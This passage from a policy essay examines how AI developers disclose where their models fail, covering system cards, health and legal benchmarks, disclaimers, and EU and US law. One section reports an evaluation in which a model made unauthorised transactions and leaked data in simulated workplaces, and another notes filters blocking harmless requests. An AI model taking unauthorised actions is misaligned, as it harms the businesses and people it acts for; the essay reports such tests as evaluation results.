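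The legal test has a similar problem. An AI grader checks each piece of work against a list of requirements, typically 56, and a task counts as a pass only if the work meets them all. Fable 5.1 passed only 19% of the tasks, although it met 91% of the requirements, which means it missed about five on a typical task. A lawyer would want to know which requirements it tends to miss, and whether it does worse in her field. A single figure for 24 practice areas would hide a gap like the one between health law and family law in Vals AI's benchmark.

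Small sample sizes are a reasonable argument for leaving out the breakdown by practice area. Anthropic used 1,235 legal tasks, or about 51 per area if they were evenly spread. With a pass rate near 19%, each area's score would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and readers might make too much of small differences. But scores published with their margins of error would still reveal a gap as wide as the one Vals AI found.

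In health, the two cards could leave a hospital more confused about which model to choose. On HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' requests, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 74.2% to 68.2% before scores are adjusted for length, but Astra leads by 64.7% to 62.1% afterward. The comparison is also rough because Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader. Neither card breaks the score down by specialty or by type of task (consultations, paperwork and research). In *PhysicianBench*, the type of task had a more consistent effect than the specialty, so a breakdown by type of task alone would help.

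OpenAI does give separate scores for its full set of general health questions and for a harder set, HealthBench Hard. GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3% on the full set and 36.6% on HealthBench Hard. The gap is large, but a patient cannot tell whether her own question counts as "hard".

OpenAI's test of factual errors comes closest to providing the data a failure map would need. The company collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake, removed identifying details and checked whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, also made mistakes. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it spends little time reasoning. The hallucinations section compares error rates between models but not between topics. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the rates aren't typical.

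If OpenAI sorted the same conversations by subject, it could tell users where people most often catch mistakes. The results would still leave out mistakes that users don't notice. The lawyer in Philadelphia, for example, would never have reported the answer that omitted the March ruling.

### Where the cards are specific

Both cards are much more detailed about what a model might do without permission. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave it deliberately ambiguous instructions. Without a policy telling the model when to ask for approval, 3.4% of outcomes were harmful overall, but the rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions and 4.3% for data leaks. OpenAI found no destructive actions or weakened security. With the approval policy, which is the default for users, unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%, while leaks stayed about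 the same at 4.5%.

A business could use this table much as it would use a failure map. It could require a person to approve payments, knowing that the approval policy does little to prevent leaks. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower, but the kinds of action to watch may well be the same. A developer could report medical errors in the same way.

Developers disclose some useful information about weaknesses where the affected users are unlikely to look. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, quotes the card's results from an exercise with teams of scientists. Most participants thought their task would have been impossible in the time allowed without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data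 but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how original a small variation on existing work was, and cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem.

That would make a good map entry because it covers both a strength and a weakness and describes each by task. A doctoral student who asks the model whether her idea is new would benefit from reading it. But the finding is in the card's assessment of biological threats, which she has little reason to read.

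The September card has a similar example in a note on why scores from different laboratories disagree. On OfficeQA, a test that uses PDF documents, all models do substantially worse when they read the original files instead of extracted text. The data company Databricks, which had models read the documents as images, measured 57.9% for the earlier Claude Fable 5 on one version of the test. Users can tell whether they have given a model a PDF or plain text, so this weakness would be easy to turn into advice.

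The card also gives the model's training cutoff date, June 2026. For someone using the model without web search, that date is a clearer guide to where the model is likely to fail than any topic could be, because she can usually tell whether her question is about something more recent.

Anthropic also lists gaps in its own tests. Most of the simulated conversations in its main test of misbehaviour were in English, so the results underweight problems that are more common in other languages. A failure map could list its untested areas in the same way.

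Safeguards can also cause failures. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a risky request about biology or cybersecurity, they can end the conversation or pass it to another Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters also stop some harmless requests. In a test of everyday office tasks, the filters interfered with 15 of 324 runs. Another model took over in 11 of them, and the other four ended early. A map of Fable 5.1's failures would therefore need to cover the whole system, because a different model may answer on some topics.

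### Scores from the best settings

A published score may also come from a setting that the user does not have. OpenAI's blog post about GPT-6 Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Effort means how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Developers can run the same test under several conditions and publish the highest result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who spoke to Fortune, found that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

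Anthropic likewise used maximum effort for the health and language scores in its card, though it labels them clearly. Users at a lower setting may get worse answers, and the gap could be wider on some topics than on others. Deployers need scores for the settings their own users get, so a hospital that limits reasoning to save money would have to run the test again.

The figures can also change after publication. OpenAI's card has a log of corrections and additions, with six entries in September. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. A public log like this is good practice, and a failure map would need one too.

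### What the products themselves tell people

Few users will read a system card before asking a question, so notices in the product and its publicity matter more. Thomson Reuters' help pages for its Westlaw legal research tools give only general warnings, and the company could easily add one line on the kinds of research in which the tools miss most.

In medicine, publicity about progress can make it hard to tell whether a known weakness remains. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people link their medical records and wellness apps. The first independent safety review found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the test scenarios, according to RTTNews' *Independent review raises safety concerns over ChatGPT Health feature*, though the figure may apply only to the emergencies among them. OpenAI has since announced that a newer model,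 GPT-5.5 Instant, recognises urgent situations better, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*.

The improvement may be real, and it concerns the same weakness, but "better" could mean that the system now misjudges one emergency in 20 or one in three. A user with chest pain needs to know which. OpenAI could show this by repeating the independent test and publishing the old and new results together. Many people are affected, since by OpenAI's count more than 230 million a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

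Launch announcements naturally focus on strengths. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) opens with the model's achievements, including two solved problems in black hole physics and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such impressive results could lead readers to expect the model to be good at everything, including judging whether a research idea is new.

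### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models used to say fairly often that they were not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured the change in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They took 500 questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they asked 17 language models released since 2022 each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated its own limits, as in "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

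| Year of the models | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The fall is real but less smooth than it looks in the yearly figures. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, and the other eight models must have averaged only about 1%. Most developers had therefore nearly stopped including disclaimers by 2024, with Google's model as the main exception. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

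Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that the share given disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%. Disclaimers on images therefore became less common, but not as rare as the 1.05% figure suggests.

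Even when disclaimers were common, they did not show users where a model was likely to fail. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on the safety of medicines. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have been more cautious about emotionally sensitive subjects. A parent asking about a drug dose would almost never have seen a disclaimer, whether or not the model answered such questions accurately.

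More accurate models also gave fewer disclaimers on images, though this may simply be because newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers. The pattern worries Sharma and colleagues because an accurate model can still be wrong, and a confident answer may persuade people not to check. They want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. But users would soon ignore a notice on every answer, just as doctors click away hospital alerts.

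The researchers sent their questions to the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed any permanent notice that a product displays near the chat box. The study therefore measures what models write, and many users may still see a general disclaimer.

### Advice to see a doctor

AI models' answers to medical questions rarely include a statement that the model is not a doctor, but they almost always include a referral to one. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025 on 227 questions from real patients. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer.

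This doesn't contradict the study by Sharma and colleagues, who deliberately excluded phrases such as "consult your physician". Grok 3 never stated its limits in that study, but in Reis's it told people plainly or urgently to see a professional in 89% of its answers. The questions also differed. Reis chose people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone, and a referral is a natural answer to them. Referrals may be less common in answers about doses or drug interactions.

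A referral to a professional is more useful than "I am an AI" because it tells users what to do. But if nearly every answer contains one, it no longer helps them decide which answers to act on. A doctor and a psychologist had judged a third of the questions low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. Most of the models still usually told those users to see a professional.

The wording became stronger for more urgent questions, though not very precisely. GPT-4o told people to seek help urgently in only 23 answers, two of them to low-urgency questions, so it did this for at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency questions. Claude Sonnet 4 did it in 87 answers, at least 47 of them to less urgent questions. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o also rated the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of two doctors for some models.

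Urgency is also different from the risk that the model is wrong. A model may be very reliable on an urgent question, such as the signs of a heart attack, and unreliable on one that probably isn't urgent, such as a vitamin dose. Reis did not check whether the advice was correct, so the study can't show whether the models made more referrals where they made more mistakes. Newer models may differ in both their referrals and their mistakes.

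### What developers knew and who reads the documents

An audit can establish that a document omits a weakness, but rarely why. In one case the developer clearly had the figures, since Anthropic could not have calculated an average for 42 languages without results from each. It may have considered the breakdown too long or too uncertain for the card, or it may publish one elsewhere, such as in its technical documentation for programmers. A company could also leave out a low score because it looks bad, and the card would be the same whatever the reason.

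In other cases, the developer may not know either. OpenAI has the conversations in which users reported errors, but the hallucinations section of its card doesn't indicate whether anyone has sorted them by subject. Outside researchers can find a weak spot, as *HealMed* did with Zulu, but they would need internal test records from the company to know whether the company had already found that weak spot.

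The documents also contain no evidence about their readers, but developers and deployers could collect some. A hospital could record how many of its doctors open the help page for an AI tool, then ask a sample of them which cases the tool handles badly. If most can't name one, publishing a longer document is unlikely to help. A document can also mislead careful readers if it changes after they read it. A hospital that copied OpenAI's health scores into its guidance on 3 September would have kept using the wrong figures until someone checked the card again and found the correction.

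## Laws, liability and professional rules

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to put in a system card or help page. The main European and American rules require some developers to inform hospitals and other companies about known weaknesses, but none requires anyone to tell a patient, or a person searching the web, which kinds of question a model often gets wrong. The EU has postponed its strictest rules until 2027 and 2028, and the closest American equivalent will end on 28 December 2026.

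### The EU's AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to disclose where their AI systems are likely to fail. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices and the software that emergency departments use to sort patients by urgency. The provider must give the deployer instructions that state how accurate the system is and which known and foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse. "When appropriate", they must describe how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

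A hospital that buys a scan reader should therefore learn that the reader is weak on images of small children, but how much detail the hospital will get is less certain. The article sets no error rate above which a provider must list a weakness, and no rule for how finely to divide patients into groups. One provider might give a figure for children under five, while another might write only that accuracy varies with age.

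Technical standards could settle such details, but most of them are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the postponement on 29 June 2026, as Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports, and it was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties that matter for failure maps now start on these dates:

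| Who must inform whom | About what | From |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model to companies that build it into products | The model's capabilities and limitations | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a chatbot to its users | That they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a stand-alone high-risk system, such as triage software, to the deployer | Accuracy, risks and performance for groups | 2 December 2027 |
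| Deployer of such a system to the people it helps to judge | That the deployer is using AI | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of high-risk AI in a medical device to the deployer | Accuracy, risks and performance for groups | 2 August 2028 |

Once the hospital receives the instructions, Article 26 requires it to follow them and to assign oversight to trained, competent people. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that they can understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. The radiologists should therefore learn about the weak spot, but neither article requires the hospital to tell a parent.

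An emergency patient will get slightly more, because from December 2027 the hospital must tell her that software helped to rank her case. It won't have to tell her whether the software tends to rank women too low, as DeepSeek's model did in the triage tests. The rule covers only stand-alone systems, so it won't require even that notice for a patient whose scan goes through an AI medical device. Europe's existing medical device rules partly make up for this by requiring instructions that describe a device's limitations and, where relevant, enable the user to brief the patient about them.

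Legal research tools are high-risk only if the provider intends them for judges or arbitrators. The same software sold to a law firm is not high-risk, even though it would miss the same rulings. Ordinary chatbots and search engines usually aren't high-risk either, so their users are entitled to know that they are dealing with an AI, but not where it is likely to fail.

The documentation for general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses, must give a company that builds the model into its own product "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. But the Act's list of minimum contents covers matters such as intended tasks, input formats and training data, and doesn't include error rates by language or topic. A hospital that only subscribes to a finished product has no right to these documents. The Act also exempts many models released under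 open-source licences from this requirement, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. In *HealMed*, the models that anyone can download had by far the largest gaps in Swahili and Zulu, so the exemption may apply to some of the models for which this information is most useful.

### American medicine

In the United States, the FDA regulates some medical AI as devices. Its general labelling rules require makers of prescription devices to inform practitioners about hazards, side effects and necessary precautions. More specific advice exists only in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which includes an example of a model card. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, and the FDA has put it on its "B-list" of planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports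 that AI was still among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so the draft has probably not been finalized. For devices built on generative AI, the FDA had issued only a discussion paper by August 2026 (FDA, 2026).

Much of the software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device, because Congress excluded many programs that support a professional's decision, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Some of these programs are built into electronic health records, for which a different agency had created something close to a failure map.

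That agency is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. They include the tool's intended patients, its known risks and limits, how well it performs and who paid for it, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

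Less than two years later, ONC abolished the requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), usually called HTI-5, came out in late October. From 28 December, it removes the source attributes and the developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. ONC had planned to delete 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It deleted only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still dropped the source attributes. Developers will also avoid federal audits of how they monitor "model drift", a gradual loss of accuracy after release, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. A map of where an ageing model fails depends on that monitoring.

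ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. That is plausible, and it is a good argument against relying on a document that busy people have to look up, but a weaker argument against informing institutions. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. These teams can read one page and then keep the tool away from the cases it handles badly, so clinicians don't have to read the card themselves.

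The agency also cited the cost to developers. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but it is unclear how much of that is due to the model cards.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they ask for it again with every update. This will be easier for a large hospital chain than for a rural clinic. For many of these tools, the remaining federal protection is a rule against discrimination, which requires hospitals that take federal money to look for tools that use traits such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule might catch a triage tool that ranks women too low, but it would do nothing about a tool that plans treatment badly for everyone. It also gives patients no right to hear what the hospital found.

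Customers can learn a lot by checking an AI supplier's work, as Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has done. In 2026 it began a trial in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in six states. Within three months it had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers, partly over denials that seemed to be wrong. It did not tell the public, and the records came out only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. That is not an error rate, because the software may have been right to leave some of those requests to a human. But with a breakdown by treatment, doctors would have known which requests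 to challenge.

Some states require hospitals to tell patients that they are using AI. In California, a clinic that sends a patient clinical information written by generative AI must label it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read the message first. This law is one of the most direct in the country, but it requires the same notice on a message in English about a cold as on one in Zulu about a child's dose, regardless of how likely the AI is to make a mistake.

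### Failure to warn

People who suffer harm can also sue. In most American states, a product can be defective because its maker failed to warn about a risk it knew or should have known about. The injured person generally has to prove that a reasonable warning would have prevented the harm. A developer could cite the research on warnings to argue that doctors dismiss most drug alerts and would have dismissed this warning too. Some states make the injured person's case easier to prove by presuming that people follow adequate warnings.

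Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor does not also have to warn the patient, because the doctor is better placed to weigh the risk. Many courts also apply it to medical devices. If they apply it to AI, a developer could meet its duty to warn by telling radiologists that its model is weak on scans of small children. Parents would then learn of the weakness only if a radiologist chose to mention it.

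The doctrine works well when the doctor reads the warning and acts on it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, makes an exception when the manufacturer knows that no health professional will be able to reduce the risk. A parent who asks a chatbot about a dose at two in the morning seems to fit that exception.

Doctors have their own duty to inform patients before treatment. In Britain and about half of American states, they must disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider important. A reasonable patient might well consider it important that an AI tool misses twice as many tumours in patients like her, but there is little case law on whether a doctor must discuss the software as well as the treatment.

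Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answer is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer could be treated as either a design flaw or an expressed idea.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. But its preamble excludes information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a health column that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead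 of minutes. A chatbot that made the same mistake would have generated the advice itself, so a court might treat the mistake as a software defect rather than as bad information, but the directive is too new for anyone to know.

The lawyer in Philadelphia would get little help from product liability law in Europe or the United States. The European directive covers injury and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses, and American law has a similar limit. If her client loses because of the missing March ruling, he is more likely to sue her than the software company.

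### Why a warning may not excuse a defect

A developer can't make a dangerous product acceptable just by describing the danger. Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of its product should do so, and a warning is no substitute. The preamble to the European directive is similar, and adds that a company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If a developer could cheaply make its chatbot look up children's doses in a drug reference, but instead published the chatbot's error rate on those doses, it would still be exposed to liability.

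The warning also has to reach people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger after a chatbot on its website misinformed him about refunds for travel to a funeral. The airline pointed out that another page of the site had the correct rule, but the tribunal found that the passenger had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. A tribunal could likewise hold a deployer liable if its warning about where the model is likely to fail is on a page that nobody visits.

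What a published map does in court will depend partly on who brings the case. Suppose that a map gives an error rate of 30 in 100 for children's doses, and a parent sues over a dose that harmed her child. The map proves that the developer knew of the risk. It also supplies a number that injured people rarely have. Some American courts judge negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution although

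$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the harm. To continue with made-up figures, let the chatbot answer 1,000 such questions a month, so that 300 answers are wrong, and let one wrong answer in 200 cause harm worth $50,000. The expected harm is $75,000 a month. If a button that calls a pharmacist would prevent a third of it, the developer can save users $25,000 a month, and would look negligent if the button cost $10,000.

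The developer would use the same entry to argue that the parent had a clear warning and ignored it. If that argument succeeded, it would reduce the damages she could recover in many states. The argument would be stronger if the warning had appeared above the answer. A hospital would be in a weaker position if it had the map and still used the tool on the cases listed there without a second reader, because it could hardly claim that the error was unexpected.

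An error outside the listed regions could be the hardest for a developer to defend, because the user could argue that the map led her to believe the answer was safe. This argument applies the implied truth effect to liability. Publishing the error rate outside the regions and marking what nobody has tested would weaken it.

Companies might conclude that it is safer not to test. American evidence law partly reduces this incentive, because a claimant in federal court generally cannot use a warning added after an accident to prove that the product was defective. The European directive goes further by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A company that had not tested its product would have no results to disclose, but it could still be liable for the defect.

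### Lawyers and invented citations

Professional rules make lawyers responsible for how they use AI tools. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises lawyers to understand the limits of the particular AI tool they use and to check its output as far as the task requires. The opinion is not binding, but state authorities that discipline lawyers use rules based on the association's own. It does not require the companies that sell the tools to tell lawyers about the tools' limits.

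The opinion also accepts that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. That advice is risky when the lawyer doesn't know the tool's error rates. *Hallucination-Free?* found that the legal products it tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, and a lawyer's good experience may come from areas of law where the tool is strong.

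Lawyers must consult their clients about AI in some circumstances, such as when its output will influence an important decision in the case. A client could therefore learn that a model helped assess his chances in court, but he would learn that it is weak on local rulings only if his lawyer knew.

Courts have punished many lawyers for submitting false citations generated by AI. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Two years later, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyer who drafted it had used Google's Gemini and two specialised legal products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. Damien Charlotin, a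 researcher in Paris who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, had recorded more than 500 worldwide by late 2025. The total has grown since, and many of the decisions involve people who represented themselves.

These sanctions give lawyers a strong reason to look up every citation. A failure map would add little, since the check takes a few minutes and works on any topic. Lawyers are less likely to be sanctioned for omissions. The association's rules require a lawyer to tell the court about a directly adverse decision from a controlling court, but only if she knows of it. The lawyer in the example had never seen the March ruling, and it did not bind the court because it came from a fellow trial judge, so she is unlikely to be fined for leaving it out.

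A published map of the tool's failures could change that. If the lawyer could have read that her research assistant misses 45 of 100 relevant local rulings, it would be harder to call a search with that tool alone reasonable, and a client who sued her for malpractice could cite the figure. Disclosure would protect her clients better but increase her risk of liability.

### Search and consumer protection

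Users of a free search tool have no professional to sue and usually no injury large enough to justify a lawsuit, so their main protection is consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something important, whether by a false statement or by a half-truth that leaves out a crucial fact.

In 2025, the FTC brought a case almost exactly about a failure region against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained only on academic writing and was right 53% of the time on general text. The company had to stop making accuracy claims it could not support. In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which had promoted its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human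 lawyer. DoNotPay agreed in September 2024 to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers of the limits of its legal services.

Texas went further in a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records. The company had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, which the state's attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell its customers about any limitations it knew of or could reasonably discover, including the risks to patients from wrong output. It must also give customers what they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. These terms come close to requiring Pieces to tell customers where its software is likely to fail, but they bind only one company, and the duty is owed to hospitals, not patients.

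All three companies got into trouble because of what they had advertised. A search company that makes no claims about accuracy and prints "AI can make mistakes" under every answer is much harder for a regulator to accuse of deception. Deception law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their notices as vague as possible.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, and it once did so over a company's silence about a known danger. International Harvester had sold tractors whose hot fuel could spray out when a farmer loosened the cap, and for years it did not properly warn owners. In 1984 the FTC found this silence unfair. It did not find it deceptive, because the company had made no misleading claim. To count as unfair, a practice must cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer's silence might meet that test if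 the developer knew its search tool often gave wrong advice about overdoses and users had no way to tell, but it would not if the tool were only weak on obscure film directors.

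## What users ask for, and the arguments over a duty to tell them

Companies may owe their users more than the law requires. Doctors and patients say they want to know an AI's limits, though people who receive this information do not always use it. The moral case for telling users is strongest when a deployer knows about a serious weakness, users can't see it, and they have a better alternative. If they have no better alternative, repairing the weakness or passing the question to someone who can answer it usually helps more than telling them.

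### What pathologists wanted to know

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the AI's known strengths and limitations, its general tendencies, and what its designers had optimised it for, as well as the reasons for each prediction. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

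Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) then tried to supply this information, as they describe in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*. Accuracy figures alone were of little use, because the pathologists did not know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. They wanted to know, for example, when they placed a cancer in grade group 2, how likely they were to be grading it too high and how likely the AI was to do so.

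The team found that the AI was especially good at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2, where pathologists risk grading too high. In the training slides, pathologists were therefore advised to consider the AI's answer carefully if they were unsure between the two groups and the AI chose grade group 1. In the decision model, too, a map is useful only if it compares the AI with the user's alternative.

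Twenty pathologists saw the slides before a study and received a short reminder every week, but only nine of the 17 who gave feedback mentioned the advice afterwards. With the AI's help, those nine were right on 78% of cases, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups were about equal, at 71% and 69%. This is weak evidence that the advice helped, because the researchers made the comparison after the fact and people who remember advice may simply be more attentive.

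### What patients say they want

*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports online discussions with 42 American patients about AI in heart care. The patients wanted to know how accurate a tool was, what its limits were and who had made it. One wanted to know that "people like me" had taken part in the tests, which is close to asking for a failure map by type of patient. Thirty-three of the 42 thought AI software needed labels, but 34 had at least a bachelor's degree, so the group was far from typical.

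Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also asked about accuracy and limitations, and many wanted to hear about them before AI was used in their care. Other patients are content to leave this to professionals. One man in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, some people felt no need to know about an AI tool because they trusted Britain's National Health Service to have tested it.

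National polls have larger samples but use simpler questions. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June. 72% said it was extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them about using AI in their care, and 46% were not sure whether their doctors had ever used it. The survey did not cover whether people wanted to be told where the AI was likely to fail.

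Polls also miss many of the people most affected when AI models work less well in some languages than in others. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans across demographic groups say it is highly important* includes only English speakers in its figures for Asian adults. The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) polled people in English and Spanish.

Comparable studies of lawyers and search users are hard to find. Search users may have had little occasion to consider whether they want to be told where AI is likely to fail. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults said they had used a search engine for health information in the past year, and 32% said they had used AI. Many search engines now put an AI summary above the results, so some of the 68% probably read AI answers without choosing to.

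### From wishes to use

In the survey by Yam and colleagues, 81% of people thought they should hear about AI that analyses their scans, and 56% wanted to hear about AI that schedules appointments. The difference suggests that people care more when the stakes are higher. But saying yes in a survey takes little effort, and it is less clear that most people would read a notice about scheduling software.

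*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes one such feature in a medical prediction tool. It showed users the past patients most similar to the current one, so that they could see where a prediction came from. The experts who helped build the tool liked the feature, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value. The pathologists who forgot the advice they had asked for are a similar case.

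Choice experiments come closer to real behaviour because people have to give something up. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash and to choose between pairs of clinic visits that used AI. People were 33 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if its AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18 points, and FDA approval added 11. So people use performance figures when they are shown them and have a choice, but few real patients have either the figures or the choice.

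Users' stated wishes are therefore better evidence of what a map of likely failures should include than of whether anyone will read it. They also bear on whether users are owed the information, since someone can have a claim to know something she would never look up.

### Four premises of a duty to tell

The moral argument for telling users about failure regions has four premises:

1. The deployer knows of a material risk, meaning one that would change what a reasonable user does.
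2. The user does not know of it.
3. The user can act on the information.
4. Telling her is cheap.

If all four hold, the duty follows from the widely shared principle that people should prevent serious harm to those who rely on them when they can do so with little sacrifice. According to Mei and colleagues, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, already requires disclosure of what systems can and cannot do.

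**The deployer knows.** Marai and colleagues saw clinicians trust a tool's predictions unconditionally when the research team knew some of them were wrong. But often nobody has collected this knowledge. When Cai and colleagues set out to list their AI's odd mistakes, they found that different engineers knew about different ones and nobody kept a record. A law firm that buys a research tool may have no test results. A duty limited to what deployers already know would reward them for not looking for failures, so it has to include what they could find out with reasonable effort.

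**The user does not know.** In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked adults whether they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Fifty-six percent were confident that they could, as were 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly. KFF did not test whether they were right. Lawyers can also misjudge where a model is weak, as the old results for the D.C. Circuit suggest. The premise is weaker for search, where people can often tell that a name is obscure.

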